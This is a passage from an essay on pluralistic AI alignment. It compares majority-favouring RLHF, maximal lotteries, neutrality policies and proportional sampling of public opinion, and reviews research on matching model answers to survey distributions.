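RLHF may not side with the majority when there are three or more possible answers, although it always did in the earlier example with two. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank their favourite colours. Three rank blue first, red second and green last. The other two rank red first, green second and blue last. The standard reward model in effect gives a colour one point each time somebody prefers it to another colour, a method known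 as the Borda count. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A model trained to maximise this reward answers "red", although three of the five people like blue best.

Without green as an option, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Adding green changes the winner, even though it is nobody's favourite colour. The example leaves out the penalty for straying from the starting model, which would soften the result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues are not reassured, because the penalty only pulls the model back towards that raw starting model, which nobody had aligned with anything.

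The same thing can happen with the question of eating meat. Suppose that of every 100 people, 60 see nothing wrong with it, 10 think it is always wrong, and 30 hold a middle position, which the other 70 all rank second. The middle position then gets 130 points, two from each of its supporters and one from everyone else. "Not wrong" gets 120 points from its own supporters, plus one from each member of the middle group who ranks it above "always wrong". If fewer than ten of them do, the middle position wins, and all 1,000 users read an answer that 30% of the public holds.

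Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing this method with a voting rule called a maximal lottery. For any two answers i and j, let the margin Mᵢⱼ be the number of people who prefer i to j minus the number who prefer j to i. A lottery π assigns a probability πᵢ to each answer. It is maximal if

Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ Mᵢⱼ π′ⱼ ≥ 0 for every rival lottery π′.

In other words, if we draw one answer from π and another from any rival lottery, and ask a random person which they prefer, the answer from π wins at least as often as it loses. When one answer beats every other in a head-to-head vote, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. "Not wrong" beats the middle position by 60 to 40 and beats "always wrong" by at least 60 to 40, so all 1,000 users read that eating meat is not wrong.

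The winner can also be a compromise. Suppose instead that 45% of the public answers "not wrong", 30% takes the middle position and 25% answers "always wrong", and that everyone prefers answers closer to their own. The middle position beats "not wrong" by 55 to 45, because the "always wrong" group sides with it, and it beats "always wrong" by 75 to 25. The maximal lottery gives the middle position every time. Random dictatorship, which uses only first choices, would give it 30% of the time.

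Maximal lotteries also suit the data that developers have, which are comparisons between pairs of replies. Developers can't work out from these comparisons what share of people like each answer best, which is a serious obstacle to proportional sampling, but a maximal lottery needs only the comparisons. In the earlier example of two towns with identical comparisons, hospitals beat both schools and police by two to one, so the rule chooses hospitals in both towns. It also doesn't matter if one answer comes in several near-identical versions, as a language model's answers always do. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time, approximates a maximal lottery, so developers already have a way to train for one.

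### When majorities run in a circle

Sometimes no answer beats every other in a majority vote. Suppose Ana ranks red above green above blue, Bob ranks blue above red above green, and Carla ranks green above blue above red. Two of the three prefer red to green, two prefer green to blue, and two prefer blue to red. Whatever colour the model names, a majority prefers another. The maximal lottery picks each colour with probability one third.

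This can't happen on the meat question if everyone prefers the answers nearest to their own. But some opponents of meat may think that killing is what matters and that a pleasant life beforehand is no excuse. For them, "it depends on the animal's life" could be the worst answer of the three. Imagine a public like this:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
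| 40% | Not wrong | Depends on the animal's life | Always wrong |
| 35% | Depends on the animal's life | Always wrong | Not wrong |
| 25% | Always wrong | Not wrong | Depends on the animal's life |

The majority preferences form a cycle. "Not wrong" beats "depends" by 65 to 35, "depends" beats "always wrong" by 75 to 25, and "always wrong" beats "not wrong" by 60 to 40.

When three answers form a cycle, each beating one and losing to another, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Here "not wrong" gets 50%, "depends" gets 20%, and "always wrong" gets 30%. A model that always answers "not wrong" ties with this lottery, because it gains 30 points of margin in the 20% of cases where the lottery gives "depends" and loses 20 points in the 30% where the lottery gives "always wrong" (0.2 × 30 = 0.3 × 20). The same holds for the other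 two answers, so no rival can do better than tie with the lottery.

The rule does randomise here, but not in proportion to public opinion. The public's first choices split 40/35/25 and the model's answers split 50/20/30, so "depends" appears less often than "always wrong" even though more people chose it.

The result is also fragile. Suppose 11 of the 35 people in the middle group switch their second choice from "always wrong" to "not wrong". "Not wrong" now beats "always wrong" by 51 to 49, which breaks the circle, and the model gives "not wrong" to everybody, even though 60% of people still rank another answer first. A proportional model's answers would stay at 40/35/25 because nobody's first choice has changed.

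Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that the rule that best reflects the population's interests is one that always chooses the option that beats every other head to head, when there is one. That standard is reasonable when people must share one outcome, such as a law or a budget, but less obviously right for an assistant, which can give different people different replies. Under this rule, no answer would reflect the views of the 40% who disagree with the majority about meat in the original 60/30/10 split.

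### Declining to take a side

An assistant that gives no verdict can't push anybody towards one, which matters more as it gains users. Its developer also doesn't have to choose whose verdict to give.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, takes roughly this approach. In the October 27, 2025 edition, OpenAI instructs the model to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". But the model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and answer plainly where there is no real moral ambiguity. OpenAI reasons that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, and that an assistant should help humanity, not shape it.

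A model can discuss a polarising topic without taking a side. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss one as an agenda in itself, because refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. It says the model should give the strongest arguments for each significant view, with space allotted according to how widely people accept the view and how much evidence supports it. On meat, that comes close to the reply that gives 60 of its 100 words to the majority's view. But the most widely accepted view may not be the best supported, and the rule doesn't specify whether acceptance or evidence should count for more.

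OpenAI also gives an example of a user who insists on an answer. The user claims that they will be punished unless the model picks a side, and the model replies that it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "yes". The example is light-hearted, but it describes a lottery with even odds. If users demanded a yes or no on whether eating meat is always wrong, a fair coin would produce "yes" half the time, though only a tenth of the public holds that view. The coin may not be fair, either, since models simulated coin flips badly in tests by Meister and colleagues.

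OpenAI has since revised the document, on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes concerned teenagers, false premises and the model's openness about its own limits. The notes list no change to the rule on contested questions, but both revisions included small edits that OpenAI didn't list.

Anthropic has a similar policy for its assistant, Claude. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), the company asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Like most professionals who deal with the public, Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. Businesses that build on Claude can turn off this default balance, for example to produce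 one-sided material for debate practice. OpenAI also lets developers change its default.

Supporters of proportional sampling would recognise one idea in Anthropic's constitution, which suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic applies this mainly to requests that a few users might misuse, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. It concludes that Claude should look for the one response that is best given everyone who might be asking. It doesn't propose sampling from several responses, though that could also be a policy.

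Developers also have political reasons for neutrality. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI". The company announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored higher for even-handedness than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about the same as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a test that Anthropic itself had designed and run. It published the test so that others could repeat it.

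An answer that seems neutral may not cover the range of views. On the 15 questions about politics, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with ratings of political slant from an earlier study, and found that replies with less slant tended to cover fewer views (a correlation of −0.41). o4-mini had the second most slanted answers in the earlier study and the highest coverage in theirs. With so few questions and only eight models, the pattern could be due to chance, but it is plausible, since a writer can avoid offending anybody by leaving out what people at either end of the range think.

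### What each design gives up

| Rival | What it gives up that proportional sampling keeps | What it keeps that proportional sampling gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every view in one reply | Short replies that commit to an answer | Each user sees the alternatives and can compare the arguments |
| One collectively chosen answer | A hearing for minorities, and answers that change gradually as opinion changes | The same answer for everybody, more users who read their own view, and attention to second choices |
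| No side taken | A direct answer for users who want one | No user gets a verdict that depends on luck |

A developer can combine some of these approaches. An assistant could set out all three views on meat, state how many people hold each, and take no side, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic ask for. Each user would then learn more about public opinion than they would from a single sampled answer, and the answer they received would not depend on chance.

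That combination needs a longer answer and a user willing to read it. Proportional sampling has a stronger case when the assistant must give one answer and can't explain it, as when a user will accept only a yes or a no. The main alternatives then are the majority's answer and OpenAI's coin flip. An agent ordering lunch must also choose one option, but it can usually ask whether its user eats meat.

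## Whose opinions count, and on which questions

A developer must choose a population before an assistant can answer "in proportion to the population", even when the assistant can give only one answer and can't explain it. Suppose a company offers the same assistant in two countries. Country A has 50 million people, 70% of whom favour legal euthanasia, and country B has 100 million, 20% of whom do.

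| Rule for setting the target | How often the assistant answers in favour |
|---|---|
| Pool all the people | 36.7% (55 million out of 150 million) |
| Average the two countries | 45% |
| Match each user's own country | 70% in A, 20% in B |
| Match the assistant's users, if 40 million live in A and 10 million in B | 60% |

The last row is based on the assumption that users have the same mix of opinions as the population of their country. Most replies are against legal euthanasia under the first rule and in favour of it under the last, although opinion within each country is unchanged.

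Wu and Bodhwani write the opinion of a whole population as a weighted average of the opinions of its groups:

P_H(y|x) = Σ w_g × P_H(y|x, g)

Here w_g is the weight of group g, and the weights add up to 1. Pooling gives A a weight of 1/3 and B 2/3, averaging gives each 1/2, and counting users gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. Surveys can estimate opinion within each country, but somebody has to choose the weights.

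Averaging the countries gives each person in A twice the influence of each person in B, which is awkward for a proposal meant to give everyone equal influence. Pooling avoids this, but people in A then mostly read the opinions of people in B, the larger country. Matching each user's country seems natural for a question about that country's laws, but for a moral question the likely answer then changes when the user crosses a border. It's also unclear why the developer should stop at countries. Matching users by region, religion and age as well would bring the assistant close to telling people what others like them already think, and each estimate would depend on fewer survey respondents.

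A model can also match the population overall while misrepresenting the groups within it. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose a given answer. A model that swaps the two percentages still gives that answer 50% of the time overall, which matches the combined population but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

### Users, citizens and everyone affected

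In political theory, the boundary problem is the question of who should have a say in a democratic decision. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, describes three main answers: everyone the decision affects, everyone subject to it, or everyone who shares national, social or cultural ties. The first two are the leading answers, but Valentini argues that neither works for every case.

Neither principle fits an assistant's answers easily. Nobody has to obey a chatbot's opinion about meat, so it's hard to say who is subject to it. A widely used assistant may affect almost everybody, so the first principle hardly narrows the group. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, accept this and count all affected people as stakeholders, including the public at large. But on the meat question, people also disagree about who is affected. Opponents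 of meat would put the animals first, and a survey can't include them.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) rejects "the values of humanity" as a target, arguing that no unified set of values exists at any useful level of detail. Proportional sampling partly avoids this objection because a distribution of opinions doesn't need to be unified, but sampling the whole world's opinions still requires comparable surveys and a set of weights.

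Citizens of one country are easier to define and survey. But Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, thinks aligning AI with a single country's principles of justice can work only up to a point, partly because advanced AI, like the internet, may be a global technology that developers can't easily divide by country.

A company might prefer to count its own users, since they are the people it serves. But the user base changes for commercial reasons. If the company in our example launched a cheap plan in country B and gained 30 million users there, its target for euthanasia would fall from 60% to 45%.

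Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the public should decide how much weight each group gets, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers. This would take the decision away from the developer, but somebody would still have to choose the council's members.

### Reweighting the people who rate replies

RLHF shapes a model according to the opinions of its annotators, the people who compare replies. They are rarely a cross-section of any public, but a developer can correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose 80% of annotators are young and 20% are old, while the public splits evenly. If 40% of the young annotators and 80% of the old ones favour some policy, unweighted support among annotators is 48%. Giving each group half the weight raises it to 60%. This works only if the older annotators think like older people in general, but people who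 rate chatbots for money may be unusual for their age.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested a more elaborate version called DemPO. It uses sortition, the method by which citizens' assemblies draw members by lot while keeping the group similar to the public. They took PRISM, an existing dataset with ratings from 1,394 people, and set quotas to match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members.

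One version of DemPO trains a model only on the panel's 5,737 comparisons. The other keeps all 57,750 comparisons but weights each person by πᵢ, their chance of being in the panel:

training loss = (1/145) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

Lᵢ is the average loss on person i's comparisons, so people don't gain influence by rating more replies. Sana and colleagues prove that this equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery might draw.

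They tested the results against 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the principles and ranked the models' replies. With the largest model they trained (8 billion parameters), the panel version beat the version trained on everybody's raw comparisons 62% of the time, while the weighted version beat it only 52%. The demographic quotas may not explain all of the gain, because the raw version also gave more influence to people who had supplied more comparisons.

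Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US group of the original study, and 27 were in the UK group. A Catholic from Manchester could therefore count toward the quota for American Catholics. Each quota also covers only one characteristic, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and of over-65s but too few women over 65. Sana and colleagues call quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

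Reweighting changes whose preferences count, but it doesn't make a model's answers proportional to public opinion, because the training method still exaggerates majorities. DemPO uses the same penalty strength, 0.1, as the earlier example in which a 60/40 split among raters became 98/2, so even a perfectly representative panel wouldn't prevent the exaggeration.

### Why a head count should affect the answer

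Once a developer has chosen a population, they still have to decide why that population's opinions should affect what the assistant says. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons developers might rely on annotators, which it calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. For example, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and Coyne reports that they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this view, the share of the public that holds an opinion doesn't matter.

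When annotators serve as evidence, they help the developer find something out. If they are judging a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, the developer can reasonably follow the majority and treat the rest as mistaken. If they are showing what a community thinks, for instance about which words are offensive, the developer needs to know how opinion is divided, so Coyne recommends keeping the percentages instead of recording only the most common answer.

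On the authority view, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public, whether or not their decision is correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". He thinks they can have this right only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions.

Proportional sampling seems to fit authority best. Evidence about a community provides the numbers the method needs, but evidence that 60% of people see nothing wrong with eating meat only supports an assistant that reports the figure. The assistant has a reason to voice people's opinions only if those people have something like authority over its answers.

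However, knowing whose opinions have authority doesn't settle how to count them. Coyne starts from majority rule, especially when people vote on many issues and everyone can expect to win sometimes. A defender of proportional answers needs to add Saunders's argument about persistent minorities.

Coyne also observes that we recoil from one randomly chosen person having much authority over us, and accept it more easily from a representative group. Proportional sampling uses a representative group to set the odds of each opinion, but each reply then follows the opinion of what is in effect one randomly chosen member. A defender can say that the group still governs the replies as a whole, though the individual user still gets an answer based on one member's opinion.

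I think the most serious difficulty is what the public has been asked.

A survey on whether eating meat is wrong doesn't show what respondents want an assistant to tell other people who ask. Somebody who thinks meat is always wrong may still want the assistant to present every side. Coyne notes that the wording of annotators' instructions matters for this reason: asking whether the system should be able to produce a reply invites them to use authority, while asking whether most people would find the reply offensive invites them to supply evidence.

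His example of a political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He would give the public authority over that choice, which is about how the model behaves. A panel with the same power over moral questions could choose proportional sampling or, equally, a reply that lists every view. The public's authority is therefore a clearer reason to let the public choose the design than to sample from its opinions.

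### What people believe and what is true

The case for counting opinions is weakest when a question has an answer that can be checked. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, use the shape of the Earth as an example. Based on a 2022 survey of American adults, they suppose that 80% of people say it is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% aren't sure. A proportional model would tell about 100 of every 1,000 users that the Earth is flat. The 10% is the share of people who believe this, not the probability that it is true, which is practically zero.

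The share of people who believe a claim can also understate how likely it is to be true, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. About 60% will usually give the right answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model that gave the majority's answer only 60% of the time would be much less accurate than one that always gave it. Wagner and Abend caution that this effect depends on the subject, since it requires people to make their mistakes independently. Adding more people doesn't help if they have all read the same false story.

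A developer could try to avoid the problem by sampling only on contested questions. That would exclude whether the Earth is flat, but it would include factual questions that nobody can yet settle, such as whether there is life elsewhere in our galaxy. If 70% of the public believe there is, that is no reason for a model to answer yes 70% of the time. Its answer should be based on the evidence and make clear how uncertain the conclusion is.

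Coyne's test is narrower and works better here. He treats public opinion as authoritative mainly on questions where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent factual or social standard settles the answer. Some philosophers think moral questions also have right answers, so it is disputed whether those questions pass the test.

Many everyday questions also mix facts with values. Some people may see nothing wrong with eating fish because they believe fish can't feel pain. If the evidence went against that belief, a developer would have to decide whether to count their answers. Including them would let a factual mistake affect the target, but excluding them would mean the target no longer matched public opinion.

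### Removing harmful answers

Some common answers are harmful. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a possible remedy, a reasonableness window that removes such answers from the target distribution before sampling.

Suppose four answers have shares of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%, and the developer removes the last. The remaining shares add up to 95%, so dividing each by 0.95 brings the total back to 100%:

| Answer | Before | After |
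|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 57.9% |
| Second | 30% | 31.6% |
| Third | 10% | 10.5% |
| Fourth | 5% | 0% |

The calculation keeps the ratios between the first three answers the same, but it also divides the fourth group's 5 points among them in proportion to their shares, so the most popular answer gains 2.9 points. If everyone in the fourth group had the third answer as their second choice, counting second choices would give 55/30/15 instead. Alternatively, the assistant could decline to answer 5% of the time, which would leave the other shares unchanged.

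Removing an answer that few people hold barely changes what most users read. The window matters much more when the harmful answer is popular, which is the case it is needed for. In a hypothetical country, 55% of adults say that a husband may sometimes hit his wife and 45% say that he never may. Without a window, about 550 of every 1,000 users would read that hitting her can be acceptable. With one, all 1,000 would read that it never is. This outcome is plainly better, but it is due entirely to the window and not to public opinion.

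### Who sets the window

Sorensen and colleagues mention three ways to decide which answers are reasonable: polling people about it, requiring a minimum level of support, or applying a top-down filter.

Requiring a minimum level of support removes unpopular answers, whether or not they are harmful. A threshold of 8% would remove a harmless opinion held by 5% of people but keep the view, held by 55%, that domestic violence is acceptable. The effect of a threshold also depends on the reference population. If the assistant sampled from the pooled population of countries A and B, where 36.7% support legal euthanasia, that view would remain under a threshold of 25%. If the assistant matched each user's country, the same threshold would remove it in B, and every user there would read the opposing view.

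Polling is unlikely to do better in the domestic violence example, because most of the 55% would presumably call their own answer reasonable. It could also bring back the majority rule that proportional sampling was supposed to replace. If 60% of people see nothing wrong with eating meat, and most of them consider the strictest opposition unreasonable, their votes could exclude that view from the distribution even though a tenth of the public holds it.

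The remaining option is a filter imposed from above, which requires somebody to make a moral judgement. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that either experts or the affected public can supply the principles and data used to align a model. They also report Schuster and Kilov's criticism that the procedures in current "democratic" proposals aren't democratic. So a developer can't make its window legitimate just by describing the process as public.

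Gabriel offers human rights as a standard that doesn't come from the developer. If people across the world broadly agree on these rights, AI systems could follow them without imposing one society's values on another. This standard would rule out approving of domestic violence even in a country where most people accept it, though that acceptance also casts some doubt on how far the agreement extends. Human rights are less helpful on a question like whether to eat meat, where the dispute is largely about animals.

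A window leaves some neutrality intact, because the developer doesn't favour any of the answers it allows, and public opinion still determines how likely each one is. On questions where every serious answer is acceptable, the developer may not need to remove anything. But it has already chosen the population, decided which questions to treat as contested, and set the limits of acceptable opinion. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which developers credit annotators with decisions that the developers largely control. A company that made all these choices and then said its assistant merely reflected the public would be open to the same criticism.

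## Whether a model can be made to match a population

Once a developer has chosen a target, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other, standard training won't make a model produce those shares. Researchers have tried changing the training objective, training on survey results, combining several reward models, and building up a country's opinion from its demographic groups. Most of these methods bring a model closer to the target, but nearly all the tests used multiple-choice questions, and people don't talk to an assistant in that format.

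### Why training exaggerates majorities

In RLHF, developers look for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus β times its distance from the starting policy. The solution has a simple form. Each reply's probability is proportional to

π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_start(y) is the probability of reply y under the starting policy and r(y) is its reward. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting policy gives each answer half of the time. The standard reward model fits the rewards so that exp(r) for A and exp(r) for B are in the ratio 70 to 30. Dividing the rewards by β then raises that ratio to the power 1/β.

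| β | Ratio of A to B | How often the model answers A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 : 30 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 70² : 30², or 4,900 : 900 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 70¹⁰ : 30¹⁰, or about 4,800 : 1 | 99.98% |

This is the same formula as the one for temperature. If the model starts out giving every answer equal probability, training with β at 0.1 produces the same shares as sampling from a perfectly proportional model at a temperature of 0.1.

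Setting β to 1 solves the problem only if the starting policy gives the two answers equally often. If 70% of raters prefer answer A but the starting policy gives it only 20% of the time, training multiplies the policy's odds of 1 to 4 by the raters' odds of 7 to 3, and the trained model gives A 37% of the time. If the starting policy gives A 99% of the time, the trained model gives it 99.6% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the minority's answer almost disappears. Stopping the training early helps a little, they say, but training still moves the model toward the wrong target.

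To check how uneven real starting policies are, they also drew pairs of replies to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B. The starting policy usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more balanced. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token multiplies a reply's probability by another number below one. The test compared individual texts, so the result doesn't mean that the starting model had one-sided opinions.

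### A bonus for variety

Xiao and colleagues propose dropping the penalty for straying from the starting policy and maximising the average of

r(y) − log π(y)

instead. The second term is larger for replies that the model seldom gives, so it works as a bonus for variety. To see why this produces the right shares, set the rewards for A and B to the natural logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3. A model that always answers A then scores −0.36, and one that answers A half of the time scores −0.09. A model that answers A 70% of the time scores exactly 0, which is the highest possible score. The bonus needs no tuning, and Xiao and colleagues prove that any other correction with the same property differs from it only by terms that don't change which policy is best.

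In practice, the plain version ruined the fluency of one of their two models. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among at each step. Standard RLHF gave the small model, OPT-1.3B, a perplexity of about 7, and the new objective raised it to about 2,300. The vocabulary contains some 50,000 tokens, and almost every string of them is nonsense that the reward model was never trained to score, so a bonus for variety can lead the model to produce nonsense. The repaired version applies the bonus only to replies that are reasonably likely under the starting policy, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest.

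To test this version, they generated two replies to each test prompt and measured how far the trained model's preference between the two diverged from the reward model's, with zero meaning a perfect match. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so the models matched their reward models better, but still not closely. Llama's replies also became more than twice as long. The raters had compared ordinary assistant replies, not positions on contested questions.

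A model can also match preferences between texts without matching the shares of answers. Suppose there are 10 ways to word the majority's answer and 30 ways to word the minority's, and the reward model treats all wordings of an answer alike. The objective gives each majority wording a weight of 70 and each minority wording a weight of 30. The majority's answer then has a total weight of 10 × 70 = 700 and the minority's has 30 × 30 = 900, so the model gives the majority's answer only 44% of the time. The experiments compared replies two at a time, so they didn't test this.

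Xiao and colleagues want a model to match a population only on prompts that have no single correct answer. A developer would therefore have to separate these prompts from the rest before training, or the model would also learn to vary its answers to arithmetic questions.

### Measuring a mismatch

To compare methods, researchers need a number for how far a model's answers are from the public's. They commonly use one of three.

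Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. It equals the fraction of replies that would have to change for the shares to match. Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the answers are: it multiplies each share that has to move by the number of steps it moves, so confusing "strongly agree" with "agree" costs less than confusing it with "strongly disagree". Jensen–Shannon distance compares both sets of shares, P and Q, with their average, M:

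√(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

It ignores the order of the answers, but it is sensitive to proportional changes, such as the doubling of a small share.

For example, if the public were asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, 60% might answer "not wrong", 30% "it depends on the animal's life" and 10% "always wrong". In the table, neighbouring answers are one step apart.

| Model's answers | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
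|---|---|---|---|
| 50/40/10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| An even third each | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Published figures aren't always comparable, because researchers may rescale the steps or use a different logarithm. The third row shows that a model that picks at random, with no information about the public, comes closer to the public by two of the three measures than a model that correctly identifies the majority's answer and always gives it.

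### What happened to early assistants

Most of this research uses two collections of survey questions. OpinionQA has about 1,500 questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey, along with the share of Americans who chose each option. GlobalOpinionQA has the same kind of data for many countries, taken from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The version that several research groups use has 2,088 questions and covers 131 countries.

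In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after developers turned them into assistants. They used GlobalOpinionQA and a 120-question personality test, and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers and people's.

| Model | US opinion, before | US opinion, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Alpaca assistant) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
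| LLaMA (Tulu assistant) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In every case but one, the assistant was further from the public than the model it came from, and the results for Japan and Germany went the same way. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution with the GPT-3 figures because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, and the researchers couldn't confirm that one of the two replacements they tested was made from the other.

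All of these models are now outdated, and the "before" versions may also have done well for a less flattering reason. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models' choices depended heavily on how the options were ordered and labelled, and every model had a substantial bias for or against the letter A.

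A bias toward option A can make a model match public opinion by accident. If the public splits 70/30 and the more popular answer is labeled A, a model that picks A 70% of the time, regardless of what answer it labels, will match exactly. If the two options are swapped, the same model will pick the more popular answer only 30% of the time.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orders of the answer choices, the models' answers moved towards an even split on every question. People divide almost evenly when a survey asks their sex and overwhelmingly answer no when it asks whether they gave birth in the past year, but the models' answers varied about as much on both questions. On average, their answers were no closer to the census than to an even split. The models also seemed to "represent" whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers, on opinion surveys as well.

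So an early model may have looked closer to the public than its assistant version partly because it was answering at random, which the distance measures penalise less than one-sidedness. I wouldn't discard the table, because Grief-Albert and colleagues later found the same difference in free-text interviews, where there are no answer letters to bias the result. But its distances probably overstate how much the early models had learned about public opinion.

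### Training on survey answers

If a survey contains the right shares, a developer can train on them directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with OpinionQA and a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. Training on multiple-choice questions normally rewards the model for one correct letter. Jo used the survey shares instead, with the loss

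−Σ P(v) log Q(v)

where P(v) is the share of respondents who chose option v and Q(v) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the two are equal. On one question, 54% of Americans called more education spending a top priority and 4% said the government shouldn't do it at all, so the model learns to give those two options about 54% and 4%.

| Version of the model | Average Wasserstein distance |
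|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| Original, with one temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Trained on survey shares, tested on new questions | 0.13 |
| Original, with the best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The comparison between the original and trained models isn't exact, because the original model's figure covers the whole dataset and the trained model's covers only the held-out questions. A single change of temperature produced about half of the improvement without teaching the model anything about particular questions. The method in the last row requires knowing the right shares in advance, so it can't be used for new questions, but it shows how much of the original error came from answers that were too concentrated or too spread out. Changing the temperature can't correct a model that ranks the options in the wrong order.

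Jo also trained separate versions of the model on one topic each and tested them on the others. Results improved for nearly every combination, most of all between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. A developer may therefore not need a poll on every question, although these were all American surveys with the same kind of wording.

Training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Jo suspects that practice in spreading probability across answer letters made the model less confident about letters in general. But when Jo asked both versions eight open questions 100 times each, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, the replies showed no discernible difference.

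This last finding is probably the most important for a chat assistant. The model had learned to choose letters more like the American public does, but Jo saw no change in its conversation. Jo read the replies for general trends and didn't count how many took each position, so he or she could have missed a modest shift. Still, a model that matches a survey when it picks letters may not match it in a chat.

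Jo also tried short written answers, using questions from the game show *Family Feud*, for which 100 people each name something. When asked what people read besides books, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. The trained model was much further from the target here. Its average total variation distance on new questions was 0.67, compared with 0.74 before training, so about two thirds of its answers would have had to change to match the respondents' answers. On a fifth of the new questions, none of its 100 attempts matched anything the respondents had said. This model also lost some of its ability to write. It stopped about a third of its short stories too early and left out the punchline of a joke.

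Part of the difficulty is a lack of data. A survey with five options and thousands of respondents estimates each option's share fairly well. But if 100 respondents can say anything, an answer that 5% of the public would give could easily turn up twice or eight times, and many rarer answers won't turn up at all. Opinions in full sentences are even harder to count, because somebody first has to decide which sentences express the same opinion.

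### Several reward models instead of one

A single reward model produces one ranking of replies, even when the public is divided. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of several reward models, each with a weight, and use each to train its own policy. A proportional assistant would draw one policy at random according to the weights and return its reply. It could also keep the same policy for a whole conversation or user.

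An ensemble makes use of a fault of RLHF, which is that it tends to concentrate a policy on one answer. On the meat question, an ensemble might have one reward function that ranks "not wrong" first, with a weight of 60%, and two others, with weights of 30% and 10%, that favour the other answers. Each policy can concentrate on its own favourite because the variety comes from picking a policy at random according to these weights.

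The ensemble has to be pairwise calibrated, which means that for every pair of replies, the combined weight of the reward functions that score the first higher should equal the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer "not wrong" to "it depends", the reward functions that score "not wrong" higher should have a total weight of 60%. An ensemble is calibrated to within ε if the squared difference between the weight and the share, averaged over prompts and pairs of replies, is at most ε.

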